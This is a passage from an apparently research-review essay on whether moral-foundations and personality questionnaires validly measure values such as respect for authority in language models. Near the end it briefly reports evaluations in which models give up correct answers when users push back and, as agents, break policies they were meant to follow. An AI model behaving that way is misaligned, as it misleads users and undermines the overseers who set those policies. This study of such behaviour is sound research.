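Across all five foundations, the most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was about 33 times as robust as the least robust, while the most susceptible model was only 1.6 times as susceptible as the least susceptible. The first ratio exaggerates the difference because it comes from dividing by a tiny spread. Even the least robust models varied by only about 0.3 points between repeats. Each repeat used an identical prompt, so this kind of robustness doesn't measure how stable the answers are under reversed scales or new wording.

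Costa and colleagues found that a model's developer explained 96% of the variation in robustness, but they found no clear difference between developers in susceptibility. They therefore attribute robustness to post-training and susceptibility to pretraining. The inference about robustness is plausible but uncertain, because developers also differ in their pretraining data.

In 13 of the 15 models, authority ratings varied more between characters than care ratings did, perhaps partly because care scores are often near the maximum and have little room to rise. A character described only as "a traditionalist who firmly believes Christmas should be celebrated only in December" averaged 4.58 on authority, while a statistician wary of misreading her data averaged 1.64. Without a character, the 15 models ranged from 1.60 to 3.20, so a one-sentence character description can change the authority score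 more than the choice of model does.

Personas can easily become stereotypes. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models the demographic details of real survey respondents. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% of the variation in the models' answers. The most capable models exaggerated the effect of political leaning at least as much as the smallest. A model told to play a conservative may therefore support authority far more uniformly than real conservatives do.

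The neutral persona that Andersen and Dichas used describes an adult Norwegian with a moderate moral outlook typical of the population. When scores from both directions of the scale were averaged, the persona reduced Gemma 4's distance from people from 3.65 to 2.05 and Qwen3-14B's from 6.26 to 2.37. It also raised Qwen3-8B's pass rate on the reversed scale from about 30% to 98%, so the questionnaire worked for that model only with the persona. The three models that had failed from the start still failed with the persona.

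The closer match is weaker evidence of Norwegian values than it seems. The word "moderate" encourages answers near the middle, and someone who ticked 4 for everything would also have a distance of about 2.0. The same problem appears in another of their experiments, in which they altered Gemma 4's internal activity with a vector meant to push it towards betrayal. The foundation scores moved closer together, loyalty rose slightly instead of falling, and the distance from Norwegians dropped to 1.87.

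Khan and colleagues tested whether prompts could steer models to answer like people from 15 countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.14 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from each other. Prompts optimised with examples of real answers reduced the ratio to 1.94. The test's design probably causes part of this gap, because it compares a model's single choices with national averages.

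They tested the second assumption using Hofstede's six dimensions. They had the models answer as people from 65 countries, then grouped the countries by their scores. In both the model and human data, groups based on one or two dimensions matched those based on all six little better than chance. A model that resembles Japan on power distance therefore may not resemble it on the other dimensions. Each model answered for only 13 of the countries, so some of the groupings may reflect differences between models.

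### How much of the instability comes from scoring

Changing a question's wording can change a model's recorded answer without changing its judgment. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, mostly about the Moral Foundations Vignettes. They asked both whether an act was wrong and whether it was right. Across all combinations of model and language, the replies were biased toward "no". On average, models judged an act wrong about 22 percentage points less often when asked whether it was wrong than when asked whether it was right. A study that asked only whether disobeying a parent is wrong would therefore make the models look more tolerant of disobedience.

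Negative questions caused the largest errors. A speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree with what she did?" with either "yes" or "no". A fixed rule for interpreting the first word contradicted the rest of the reply 31.3% of the time after negative questions and 3.3% after plain ones. Story scores based on the first word correlated at only 0.67 with scores based on the whole sentence. The whole-sentence scores correlated at 0.94 with scores from replies the model could phrase freely.

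The stories range from harmless to plainly wrong, which makes high correlations more likely. Among the plainly wrong stories alone, one model's scores in two languages correlated at only 0.43 on average. The study therefore supports reading whole sentences, but doesn't show that models rank serious authority violations consistently.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) found the same pattern in ten recent models and 20 moral dilemmas. When models rated how acceptable each course of action was, the results varied by only 0.10 to 0.21, on a scale from −1 to 1, across logically equivalent forms of the question. Yes-or-no answers shifted by as much as 0.91. The largest shift was in Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, where 0.70 came from a pull towards the word "no" and 0.21 from the position of the options. Models also stated their positions in free text, which a second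 model classified, and these positions agreed well with the ratings (a median correlation of 0.87).

This is fairly encouraging for the MFQ-30 and the vignettes, which use ratings, but less so for tests in which models can only agree or disagree. However, Huang had the models rate both sides of every dilemma on scales running in both directions, while models taking the MFQ-30 rate only one side, on a scale running in one direction.

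Some results are also stable. Röttger and colleagues found propositions on which a model took the same position however the request was phrased. The two authority questions were among the most stable on the cultural map, as measured by Nguyen and Ahmad's noise-to-signal ratio. Khan and colleagues had models judge job applicants' cover letters, which GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite ends of each Hofstede dimension. Asking the models for reasons before they judged the letters had an effect of only 0.015 for power distance, compared with 0.770 for long-term orientation. The models may have had a stable attitude to hierarchy, or they may have barely distinguished between the power-distance letters.

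### What to vary and report

A sound protocol would start by running the MFQ-30 without a persona, with the scale in both directions and the options labelled with letters as well as digits. It would use several wordings of the request and add a mirrored version of each statement, so that agreeing sometimes means valuing authority less. People would have to answer the mirrored statements too, because "Children should learn to question authority" may not be the exact opposite of the original statement. With 60 statements, two directions, two kinds of label and five wordings of the request, that makes 1,200 prompts per model, compared with the 30,000 requests per model that Costa and colleagues made.

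Some versions should offer "it depends" or "no opinion" as an answer, and a sample of free-text answers would show whether the model takes the same position without a scale. Every version should include control statements, since Qwen3-8B passed them in one direction and failed them in the other. Researchers should test personas in a separate experiment and publish the full text of each one.

Researchers should report the authority score for each version of the prompt, authority's weight relative to care and fairness, and the share of refusals and neutral answers. They should also report the model version and reasoning setting. Khan and colleagues recommend registering the design in advance, which would stop researchers from choosing the most striking version after seeing the results. If a model's authority score is above the human average in some versions and below it in others, the data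 don't support calling the model more or less deferential than people.

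## Whether the answers have the structure the questionnaires assume

A model could give the same authority score under every wording and still have no general attitude to authority. The MFQ-30 authority score adds up answers about respectful children, a soldier's orders, tradition, disorder and the different roles of men and women. Adding them makes sense only if a common trait in the respondent raises or lowers them all. Psychologists test this in people before they trust a scale, and some researchers have begun to do the same with models.

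### Six answers and one score

The usual way to write the assumption is an equation for the answer to each item:

answer = μ + λF + e

F is how much the respondent values authority compared with other respondents. The loading λ is how strongly the answer depends on F, μ is the expected answer from someone with an average F, and e covers everything specific to that item. If two items have standardised loadings of 0.7 and 0.5 and only F in common, their answers should correlate at 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35.

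*Factor analysis* infers factors from the correlations between answers. An exploratory analysis uses the correlations alone to find which items belong together. A confirmatory analysis starts from the grouping a theory predicts and measures how far the predicted correlations are from the observed ones. Moral foundations theory predicts that the authority items correlate with each other, and that authority correlates more with loyalty and purity than with care and fairness. The answers of Andersen and Dichas's Norwegian respondents fit at least part of this prediction, with a correlation of 0.67 between authority and loyalty.

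However, the factor that the items share may not be the one the scale is named after. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same number to every personality statement. If five models answered the authority items this way, each with a different number, the items would correlate perfectly and Cronbach's alpha would be 1, even though the statements had no influence on the answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, warns that training a model to be agreeable can inflate alpha in this way.

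Comparing models with people requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the items work the same way in both groups. Psychologists test whether the same items belong to the same factor in both groups, then whether the items have the same loadings (how strongly each answer is related to the factor), and then whether they have the same intercepts (the expected answer to each item at a fixed level of the factor). A difference between the groups' averages is interpretable only if the last test also holds. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) requires this last level of invariance, or its equivalent for answers on a short scale, before directly comparing the scores of models and people.

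The statement about the roles of men and women could easily fail the test for equal μ. If a model and a person value authority equally, but training against sexist remarks lowers the model's answer to this one item by 1.2 points, the model's authority average falls by 0.2 points, which equals the gap between people and the average of the 15 models that Costa and colleagues tested.

### Runs of one model are not a sample of people

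Calculating correlations across respondents requires respondents who differ, and it isn't obvious what counts as a different respondent when the subject is a language model. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, suggest that a model could be like a single average individual or like the population whose writing it learned from. Nobody can validate a questionnaire on one individual, so they assumed the model was like a population and treated each run as a person drawn from it.

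The assumption strongly affects how to interpret a model whose runs lack the human factors. Those factors describe differences between people. If one Norwegian answered the same questionnaire 400 times, her answers would vary with her mood and attention, and there is no reason why that variation should group into five foundations, even if she held firm views on all five. A model whose runs lack the factors may likewise hold firm views on all five.

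The way the questionnaire is given can also determine the correlations between items. If the model answers each statement in a new conversation with fixed settings, the expected correlation between any two items is zero. If it answers all the statements in one conversation, part of any correlation may come from its consistency with its earlier answers.

Peereboom and colleagues presented the statements together to three versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all long superseded. They collected about 400 runs from each, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1, and compared them with responses from 365 people in Britain. The varying temperature gives the answers within a run another common cause unrelated to personality, because a run at a higher temperature strays from the usual answer on many items at once.

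The respondents filled in a 60-item questionnaire on six broad personality traits and a 42-item one on dark traits such as sadism and entitlement. On some items, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same answer in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. On the dark traits, the answers of the other two models had too little in common for factors to exist. On the broad traits, the confirmatory analysis of GPT-3.5 produced correlations above 1 between factors, which is mathematically impossible, and the analysis of GPT-4 did not converge on a solution. Peereboom and colleagues could not test measurement invariance, because that test requires the expected structure to hold in each group first.

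People's answers did not fit the expected structure well either. They scored 0.75 on a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.90. But in the exploratory analysis, people's items grouped mostly by content, while the models' items, according to Lin's summary, grouped mainly by whether agreement counted for or against the trait.

Tom Sühr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. According to Lin's review, they found models that agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts, and the factors found in human answers fitted the models' answers poorly. The MFQ-30 has no reversed items to expose this tendency to agree, so on that questionnaire it would look like a single, coherent factor.

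### A questionnaire that passed

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *AI Psychometrics*. They used 13 statements that measure how useful and easy to use people find Amazon's product recommendations, and whether they intend to keep buying from Amazon. They collected 500 sets of answers from each of four older models and compared them with answers from 248 people. The statements grouped as intended in every model except Llama 2, whose alpha for purchase intentions was only 0.41. GPT-4o's alphas ranged from 0.91 to 0.96.

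The way the researchers produced the sets explains much of this success. The models' answers barely varied when the questions were repeated, so the researchers started each set with a random question and a random answer. The model then predicted the remaining answers one at a time from all the earlier ones. A set that began with strong disagreement that something was easy to use would plausibly continue like the answers of a dissatisfied customer. The random start thus made the "respondents" differ, and the model filled in opinions that usually go together.

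That knowledge was imperfect. The table shows how strongly each belief predicted purchase intentions and how much of the variation they explained together.

| | People | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of usefulness | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| Effect of ease of use | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Variation explained | 59.9% | 44.3% | 37.3% | 18.4% | 19.7% |

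Ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness for people, but usefulness mattered more for all four models. Li and colleagues still count the models as agreeing with people because every effect was positive and statistically significant, which is a lenient standard.

The same procedure would probably work on the MFQ-30, since models are trained on a lot of text by people who value both authority and loyalty. A clear authority factor would then show that a model has learned how such people answer. It would not measure how much the model itself favours authority, because how high or low each set of answers is depends on a random starting answer.

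### One component in 45 questionnaires

Using different models as the respondents is closer to how psychologists test a scale on people. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* does this with 50 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 45 questionnaires on personality, emotions, thinking styles, values and well-being. Each model received each item in a separate request, so patterns in the results can't come from a model matching its earlier answers.

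For every questionnaire, the researchers found the main factor in the models' answers and used it to give each model one score. They then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component explained 47.1% of the variation, the second 12.0% and the third 6.8%. With 50 models and 45 unrelated scores, the first component would explain only about 8% by chance. Of the 45 scores, 32 correlated with the first component at more than 0.50 in either direction, and those for empathy, mindfulness and difficulty in regulating emotions correlated with it at more than 0.90.

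The 47.1% applies to these summary scores, and the individual answers are more varied. Basing each score on the main factor also makes any general answering habit likely to show up, whereas the published scoring keys would partly cancel it out by reversing some items. Even so, a single tendency that runs through very different questionnaires seems to account for much of the difference between models' psychological profiles.

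The researchers link that tendency to claims of inner experience. In a second round, they told the models to answer as a typical human, and the variation between models fell by about 61%. The fall was especially large for some items about mental images, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to items with a larger fall correlated at 0.864 with the component. However, both use the same original answers, which makes a high correlation more likely.

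Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis then rated 300 items for six properties. Items with more inner-life content tended to correlate more positively with the component (a standardised effect of 0.23), and socially desirable items, which put the respondent in a good light, tended to correlate more negatively (−0.41). Models at one end, such as Cohere's small Command R7B, therefore tend to agree that their emotions overwhelm them, while models at the other end, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, tend to deny such experiences and present themselves favourably. The ordinary GPT-5.4 was close to the middle, so a model's developer is a poor predictor of its position.

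This interpretation is incomplete, because the six ratings together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how items relate to the component. Some of the examples also look odd, such as agreement with "I often act on the spur of the moment" appearing at the desirable end. Seven of the ten items most negatively correlated with the component, including this one, come from a questionnaire whose standard form uses 1 for "very true" and 4 for "very false". If the researchers kept that scoring, agreement with those items belongs at the opposite end, and several of them would support the link to inner experience.

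The 45 questionnaires include the MFQ-30, but the consequences for authority scores are limited. Thirteen of the questionnaires correlated with the component at 0.50 or less, and the MFQ-30 may be one of them, since it is not among the paper's examples of strong correlations. Most authority items state norms rather than feelings, so a model's readiness to claim an inner life should affect them less than it affects items about anxiety or daydreaming. Social desirability is more likely to affect them. Condemning chaos makes a respondent look good, but insisting on separate roles for men and women often makes a respondent look bad, so a desire to please could even weaken the correlations between authority items.

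The MFQ-30 on its own yielded two factors, the same number as the clusters in moral foundations theory (individualizing and binding). To tell whether the factors match the clusters, we need to know which items belong to each factor, and the 34 models that answered everything are far too few to settle this for 32 items (the 30 scored ones and two controls). The set also contained eight statements from a human study that calls its scale "a valid and reliable measure of nothing". These statements are built around a meaningless word, "gavagai", and they also yielded two factors.

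### Moral foundations inside the model

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines internal activity instead of survey answers. The researchers studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, along with the post-trained version of each. They expanded the Moral Foundations Vignettes to more than 200 scenes per foundation and recorded the list of numbers that represents a model's internal state at the end of each scene. Subtracting the average for one group of scenes from the average for another gives a direction in which the model's state moves when a text concerns, for example, authority.

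They tested the directions on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by foundation. In all seven base models, the directions distinguished posts about every foundation from comparison posts about mere social norms, so a model can represent these concepts without post-training. The differences were modest. In the median base model, a random authority post lay further along the authority direction than a random comparison post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

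Loyalty and authority nearly coincide in all 14 models. The distance between posts about loyalty and posts about authority ranged from 0.06 to 0.27 times the spread within each group. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was 0.07, compared with 0.82 between authority and sanctity. If the posts in each group follow bell curves of equal width, these distances correspond to overlaps of 97% and 68%.

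The closeness of authority and loyalty in the models resembles their correlation in people, but the rest of the arrangement doesn't match the theory. Sanctity was far from the other two binding foundations in 12 of the 14 models, and fairness was closer to authority than to care, also in 12 of the 14. The researchers describe three groups: care alone, sanctity alone, and fairness, loyalty and authority together. They suspect that training which rewards compliance helped draw the last three together. They also point out that the division into individualizing and binding foundations varies across human cultures, so a model that lacks it isn't necessarily unlike all people.

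Kirgis's vignette ratings were also correlated across the theory's clusters. Harsher ratings for authority violations went with harsher ratings for violations of care as well as sanctity.

Distances between concepts and correlations between scores are different kinds of evidence. A model may represent texts about loyalty and authority similarly because both concern groups and duties. Scores for loyalty and authority correlate when respondents who care more about one also care more about the other. A person could find the two concepts hard to separate without caring about either.

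### Changing the representation

The researchers also tested whether the directions influence survey answers. They added or subtracted a multiple of a foundation's direction from a model's internal state while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose and fell roughly in proportion to the amount added or subtracted. That amount was at most a fifth of the internal state's usual size, and general knowledge scores fell by at most 2.25 percentage points in the 11 models tested for this.

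The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers tried every layer of each model and chose the one with the largest effect in the expected direction. The effect on authority could also be weak. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, it was less than a fifth of the effect on care.

A better test used other questionnaires, with the layer already fixed. The researchers pushed each model from authority towards care and checked whether its answers about general values shifted as studies of people predict, with more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition and conformity. They did in 64 of 84 cases (14 models with six outcomes each), though the cases overlap because two of the six outcomes are averages that include the others. Several models shifted as predicted on all six outcomes, while the base version of Mistral did so on none. Political self-description moved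 as predicted in only 4 of the 14 models.

So models have internal representations of authority that can influence their answers, but a model can represent authority without valuing it. It needs some representation of authority to recognise a mutiny in a novel, whichever side its answers would favour. A direction that detects the *subject* of authority would respond both to a defence of obedience and to an attack on it, such as the Unitarian preacher's call for his congregation to defy church and government.

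Steering comes closer to evidence of a value, because it changes what the model endorses. But if the authority score rises, the added direction might have made authority seem more important, or it might only have increased agreement with statements that mention authority. Checking how the direction affects the other foundations' scores, and adding statements that oppose authority, would help distinguish these explanations. Such checks matter because in Andersen and Dichas's experiment, pushing Gemma 4 towards betrayal slightly raised its loyalty score.

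Even a clear result would show only that researchers can install a preference in a model. To call the preference the model's own, they would also have to show that the representation plays the same role without their intervention and in situations that don't resemble a questionnaire.

### What an authority score could mean

Some researchers conclude that the attribute a questionnaire is meant to measure doesn't exist in models. Peereboom and colleagues raise this possibility with their phrase "cognitive phantoms". Lin draws on the psychometrician Denny Borsboom and colleagues, who hold that a measure is valid only if the attribute exists and changes in it cause changes in the score. In people, respect for authority grows out of having parents, holding a rank and risking punishment. A model has had none of these, so its agreement that a soldier should obey may only repeat what people write.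 Stable scores don't show that the attribute exists, since, as Lin points out, a clinical thermometer in boiling water gives the same maximum reading every time.

This argument convincingly counters the claim that models value authority *as people do*. But models could still have a disposition with a different origin and similar effects, such as a tendency to side with teachers and managers consistently across unrelated requests. The failed factor analyses don't rule this out either, because repeated runs of one model are a poor test of a trait.

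The disposition may also exist but be something the questionnaire is poorly suited to measure. Lin reviews work in which Ye and colleagues derived values from models' free text and largely recovered the structure that value theory predicts, after conventional questionnaires had failed to. Lee and colleagues found sensible relationships between personality traits when models made choices in detailed scenarios. For authority, researchers could ask a model to advise a teenager who wants to ignore a curfew, or a nurse whose supervisor orders a shortcut, and score how much weight the model gives to the person in charge.

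These alternatives are promising, but structure in free text could have more than one source. If another model scores the text, its tendency to group certain values together could produce the expected pattern. The text might also reproduce familiar associations between words without reflecting any stable preference.

The most modest interpretation is that the score describes a model's answers, with no claim about inner values. For example, most of the models in Costa and colleagues' study marked care items higher than authority items under a particular prompt. Such descriptions are useful even if we don't know what underlies the answers. A developer could compare two versions of a model and notice that the newer one agrees less with every statement about obedience.

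Lin's workflow applies this caution to naming. By default, researchers label the behavior itself, for example as "agreement with pro-authority statements". A researcher who argues for a partial parallel with people can call the behavior an analogue of respect for authority. Researchers use the plain term "respect for authority" only when tests have shown that the measure works equivalently in models and people. By this standard, a researcher can report that "the model rated these authority violations as less wrong than Americans did", but it is premature to say that "the model values authority less than Americans do".

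The descriptive reading currently has the best support, but it doesn't make the total score safe to use. If models' answers to the six items aren't correlated, the individual answers are more informative than their sum. Better data may not fix this soon, because confirmatory tests normally need a few hundred respondents and most of the thousands of language models are adapted from a much smaller number of base models. The evidence that would justify calling the score a value will probably have to come from the models' behavior instead.

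## Whether the answers predict what models do when authority is at stake

If the MFQ-30 measures how much a model values authority, its scores should help predict how the model behaves outside the questionnaire. Models with higher authority scores should more often advise a teenager to respect a curfew, judge a mutiny harshly, or follow a company rule when a customer begs for an exception. Psychologists call this *predictive validity*, or *ecological validity* when the behavior comes from everyday life rather than another test.

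If the questionnaire predicts what models do, models with higher authority scores should recommend defiance less often. On average, models give authority less weight than care and fairness. Even if they also tend to advise people to stand up to their bosses, the models with the highest authority scores could still be the ones that recommend defiance most often. To test the prediction, researchers have to give several models both the questionnaire and the same set of situations, then check whether the models rank in the same order on both.

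### Sixty dilemmas about authority

In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test so far. They gave the MFQ-30 and questionnaires on sexism and racism to 17 models, from the tiny Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of these models now have successors. They put each statement in a separate prompt and ran everything five times.

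The researchers first checked reliability by making small changes to the prompts. Averaged over the 17 models, 88% of the MFQ-30 answers stayed the same when they changed only the final punctuation, 63% when they reworded the statements, and 58% when they reversed the order of the options. This is a strict standard, since even moving from 4 to 5 counts as a change, and most models were about as consistent under rewording as 144 Americans were. Some of the inconsistency is random. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 67% of its answers after the punctuation change and 62% after either of the other changes, so rewording and reversal apparently added little to its ordinary variation.

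To measure behavior, the researchers collected posts from Reddit advice forums that resembled the questionnaire's authority statements, and had GPT-4o turn them into 60 short dilemmas. In one, Julia's boss has deliberately left her colleagues out of an important event, and she has to decide whether to tell them. GPT-4o then judged whether each model's advice matched the action that respects authority, which in Julia's case means keeping quiet. Its judgments matched human ones on 88% of a sample of 100 answers from the whole set of moral dilemmas.

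The models gave pro-authority advice in only 23% to 34% of the dilemmas. The rest included advice that leaned neither way, so the models didn't necessarily oppose authority in those cases. People may also be more likely to ask strangers for help when a boss or parent has behaved badly. The study has no human advice for comparison.

The questionnaire poorly predicted which models would give more deferential advice. Across 16 models (one couldn't follow the instructions for the dilemmas), the correlations between scores and advice were negative or weakly positive for all five foundations. Jung and colleagues conclude that the test scores don't reflect how models behave.

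Nobody has shown that the answers predict what models do when authority is at stake, but the evidence is too weak to show that they don't. With only 16 models, a measured correlation of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The models also gave rather similar advice, with only about seven dilemmas out of 60 separating the most deferential from the least. Such small differences are hard to predict, especially from a questionnaire on which two in five answers change when the options are reversed.

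The study's negative correlations for sexism and racism may not reflect only attitudes either. The racism task measured whether models recommended better-off neighborhoods to white users than to Black users. Larger models tended to do this more, although they scored as less racist on the questionnaire. Small models may have learned too little about Phoenix or San Jose to tell rich neighborhoods from poor ones. When models differ this much in size, differences in factual knowledge can create or hide a correlation between a score and a behavior, and this could also happen with authority.

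Jung and colleagues also checked whether scores on the questionnaires correlate as they do in people. Models with higher authority scores tended to score higher on benevolent sexism (a correlation of 0.43), which is the view that women are pure and need men's protection. The correlation is in the expected direction but isn't statistically significant with 17 models. Some of it may also arise because the authority score includes a statement about men's and women's roles.

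An earlier study, *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024), compared questionnaire answers with judgments of concrete scenes instead of advice. Nunes and colleagues gave the MFQ and the Moral Foundations Vignettes to GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both long obsolete. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites the result as "moral hypocrisy", a gap between the models' abstract principles and their concrete judgments. Jung and colleagues summarize the study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability, which is hard to reconcile with hypocrisy. Vignette ratings are also survey answers, and two models are too few to show whether models with higher MFQ scores judge the vignettes more harshly.

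Abdulhai and colleagues selected prompts that made models express particular moral foundations, and found that these prompts also affected the models' behavior in other tasks. But even if a prompt shifts both in the same direction, that doesn't show that the foundations a model expresses predict its behavior without such a prompt.

### Parents, spouses and managers

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a model treats parents, bosses, doctors and officials in broadly the same way, which is the assumption behind a single authority score. The study collected 840 answers by putting ten personal dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on behalf of users from ten countries. American users asked in English. For the other nine countries, each dilemma came in three versions: in the local language, in the local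 language with the country named, and in English with the country named.

Two AI judges rated how individualist each answer was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 3.8. Jeripity Venkata also reports scores for personal autonomy, which averaged about 4.5, and for deference to authority, which averaged 3.15, close to the middle of the scale. That deference score is higher than one might expect from models that press users so strongly to choose for themselves.

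The figure for authority is shaky, however. It comes from only one judge, DeepSeek-V3, because the other rated nearly everything near the middle. The judge's instructions also never define the authority score. They explain the numbers only by labeling 1 strongly collectivist and 5 strongly individualist. A judge could therefore reasonably give a 5 to advice that defies authority, whereas the paper treats high scores as deference. An average near 3 might hide ratings that ran in both directions.

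The comparisons with national values have a more basic problem, which is that the paper's question numbers from the World Values Survey don't match its topics. The paper reports that the advice was 0.76 points more individualist than people in the users' countries, and that only the advice about challenging a manager was clearly more deferential, by 0.26 points. It takes the national values from Wave 7 of the survey, using Q45 for attitudes to divorce and Q75 for gender roles. But Q45 is about greater respect for authority in the survey's data for the United States, and Q75 is about confidence in universities in its data for Germany. Q71, which the paper uses for authority, appears to be about confidence in the government.

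The national scores are also on the wrong scale. The paper explains Japan's score of 5.00 on Q45 as the ceiling of the answer scale. A national average can reach the ceiling only if everyone gives the same answer, but about a fifth of Japanese respondents did not call greater respect for authority a bad thing. The calculation apparently stretched the scale so that the highest country got a 5 and the lowest a 1. A gap between such a score and a judge's rating of advice has no clear meaning. The gap also depends heavily on the question used. Replacing Q71 with the real authority question would change the gap for the manager dilemma from −0.26 to about +0.7.

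The advice ratings don't depend on the survey, and we can recover them by adding the reported gaps back to the published national scores. The table shows five of the dilemmas.

| Dilemma | Average individualism of the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| A husband expects his wife to give up her career | 4.3 |
| A family presses for an arranged marriage | 4.2 |
| Both families oppose a divorce | 3.9 |
| A religious event clashes with a chance to present one's work | 3.2 |
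| A manager has made a harmful decision | 3.1 |

The models were therefore much more cautious about confronting a manager than about resisting a husband or parents. They were also more cautious about the manager than about a doctor whose treatment the patient doubts. No authority statement in the MFQ-30 mentions a manager, a spouse or a doctor, so the authority total could hardly predict these differences.

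The data don't quite support calling this a contrast between personal and workplace advice, because only one of the ten dilemmas is about obeying someone at work, and the advice about the religious event was nearly as cautious. The user in the manager dilemma also explains that open objections are considered disrespectful and can seriously damage a career, so even a friend with no respect for managers might suggest raising the matter privately. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models picked up their caution from professional texts such as HR guides, but prudence would explain it just as well. Removing the threat to the user's career from the dilemma would help separate the two explanations.

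Political role-play seems to bring out less deference. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Grok 4.1, on 20 scenarios about topics such as minimum wages and police cameras. Each scenario had four stages, with growing pressure to take a side. Three AI judges scored the replies from 0 to 20 on ten traits. Authority deference had the lowest average, 6.42, with all eight models scoring between 5.11 and 7.94. Egalitarianism averaged 14.51. (The paper's text gives 6.14 for authority deference, but its results table shows that this is Gemini's score.)

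The judges rated how strongly a reply *displayed* each trait, so a reply about the minimum wage that never mentions authority can score low here without being defiant. Some scenarios also give the model's character good reason to resist, such as one in which cameras falsely flag him and the police interrogate him. Khetan and Khetan acknowledge that they can't fully separate the model's tendencies from those of the character it plays.

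In their study, Grok was the only model that leaned to the right, and it had the highest score for tradition, but its authority score of 5.60 was below average. Among Americans, conservatism and respect for authority tend to go together, so someone who knew only Grok's politics would have wrongly expected a higher authority score. The models also committed themselves more in the role-play than when asked directly for their views, averaging 4.47 rather than 3.08 on a scale from 0 to 5. A neutral answer to a survey question may therefore be a poor predictor of what a model does when it has to make a decision.

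### Stated values and chosen actions

Two studies compare a model's answers to questions about its values with the actions it selects. Both use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, which covers obedience, conformity and tradition as well as values such as independence and pleasure.

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, asked seven models how much they agreed with each of 56 values in 132 contexts, such as work in India or religion in the United States. The models then chose between two described actions, one expressing the value and one going against it. The choice conflicted with the stated agreement or disagreement in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

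Many of these matches were easy to get because the models endorsed most values in both tasks. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, therefore focuses on the values a model rejected. It would be 1 if the model rejected exactly the same values in its statements and its choices. GPT-4o-mini scored highest, at 0.56, and the much older GPT-3.5-turbo scored lowest, at 0.18.

GPT-4o-mini was fairly consistent, since it tended to reject both "Authority" and "Obedient" in its statements and in its choices. But in Schwartz's list of values, authority means the right to lead or command. A model that rejects it may only be declining to give orders and could still follow them. "Obedient" is closer to what the moral foundations scale measures.

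The "actions" are also sentences that a language model wrote to express a value, and some express it badly. In one supposed conflict, a model rejected social power but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and hold everyone to deadlines. Many people who dislike domination would do the same if they ran a project.

Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, used more natural situations. They wrote 15,000 multiple-choice questions about 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit, each with four options reflecting different values. Ten models and 47 Americans answered these questions and a standard 40-item values questionnaire, though each American saw only a sample of the situations. The researchers then compared each group's ratings of the ten values with how often it chose options reflecting them. The correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people.

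Huang and colleagues conclude that models and people share a gap between knowing and acting. With only ten values, however, neither correlation differs significantly from zero or from the other. The correlations also measure only whether a group's choices express the values it rates highly. The question about authority scores is whether a model that rates conformity higher than other models do also chooses to conform more often, and the correlations don't test that.

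In this study, the models' choices were nearly identical, so there were almost no differences between models for a questionnaire to predict. Correlations between any two models' choices were at least 0.99, while those between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models also differed little in how much pro-authority advice they gave in the 60 Reddit dilemmas. Differences between models' authority scores may thus be real but irrelevant to ordinary advice, or they may mostly reflect how each model handles questionnaires. There is some support for the second explanation, since rewording the prompts changed the questionnaire scores by about 9% on average but the choices by only 2.5%.

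### Whether models are describing themselves

Some survey items, such as the MFQ-30 statement about the soldier, require respondents to predict their own behavior. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested how well models make such predictions. They ran 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, through nine evaluations that measured behaviors such as giving up a correct answer when a user pushes back. The models then estimated how often they would show each behavior in different situations.

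When the models saw only a description of the situation, the average correlation between their predictions of their own behavior and their actual rates was only 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised it to 0.24. The same models' estimates for "capable AI agents in general" were just as predictive (0.28), and the average of *other* models' estimates of their own behavior was more predictive (0.35). The frontier models were not clearly better than the smaller ones at predicting their own behavior.

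None of the nine evaluations directly tests deference to authority. The closest are two in which a model works as an agent under a policy it is supposed to follow. Models differed greatly in which situations led them to break the policy, so each had distinctive behavior to predict. Yet their forecasts from a description correlated with their behavior at only 0.01 and 0.08 in the two evaluations. This gives reason to doubt that answers to the soldier item predict behavior, although a long interaction with a customer is hard to forecast from its opening.

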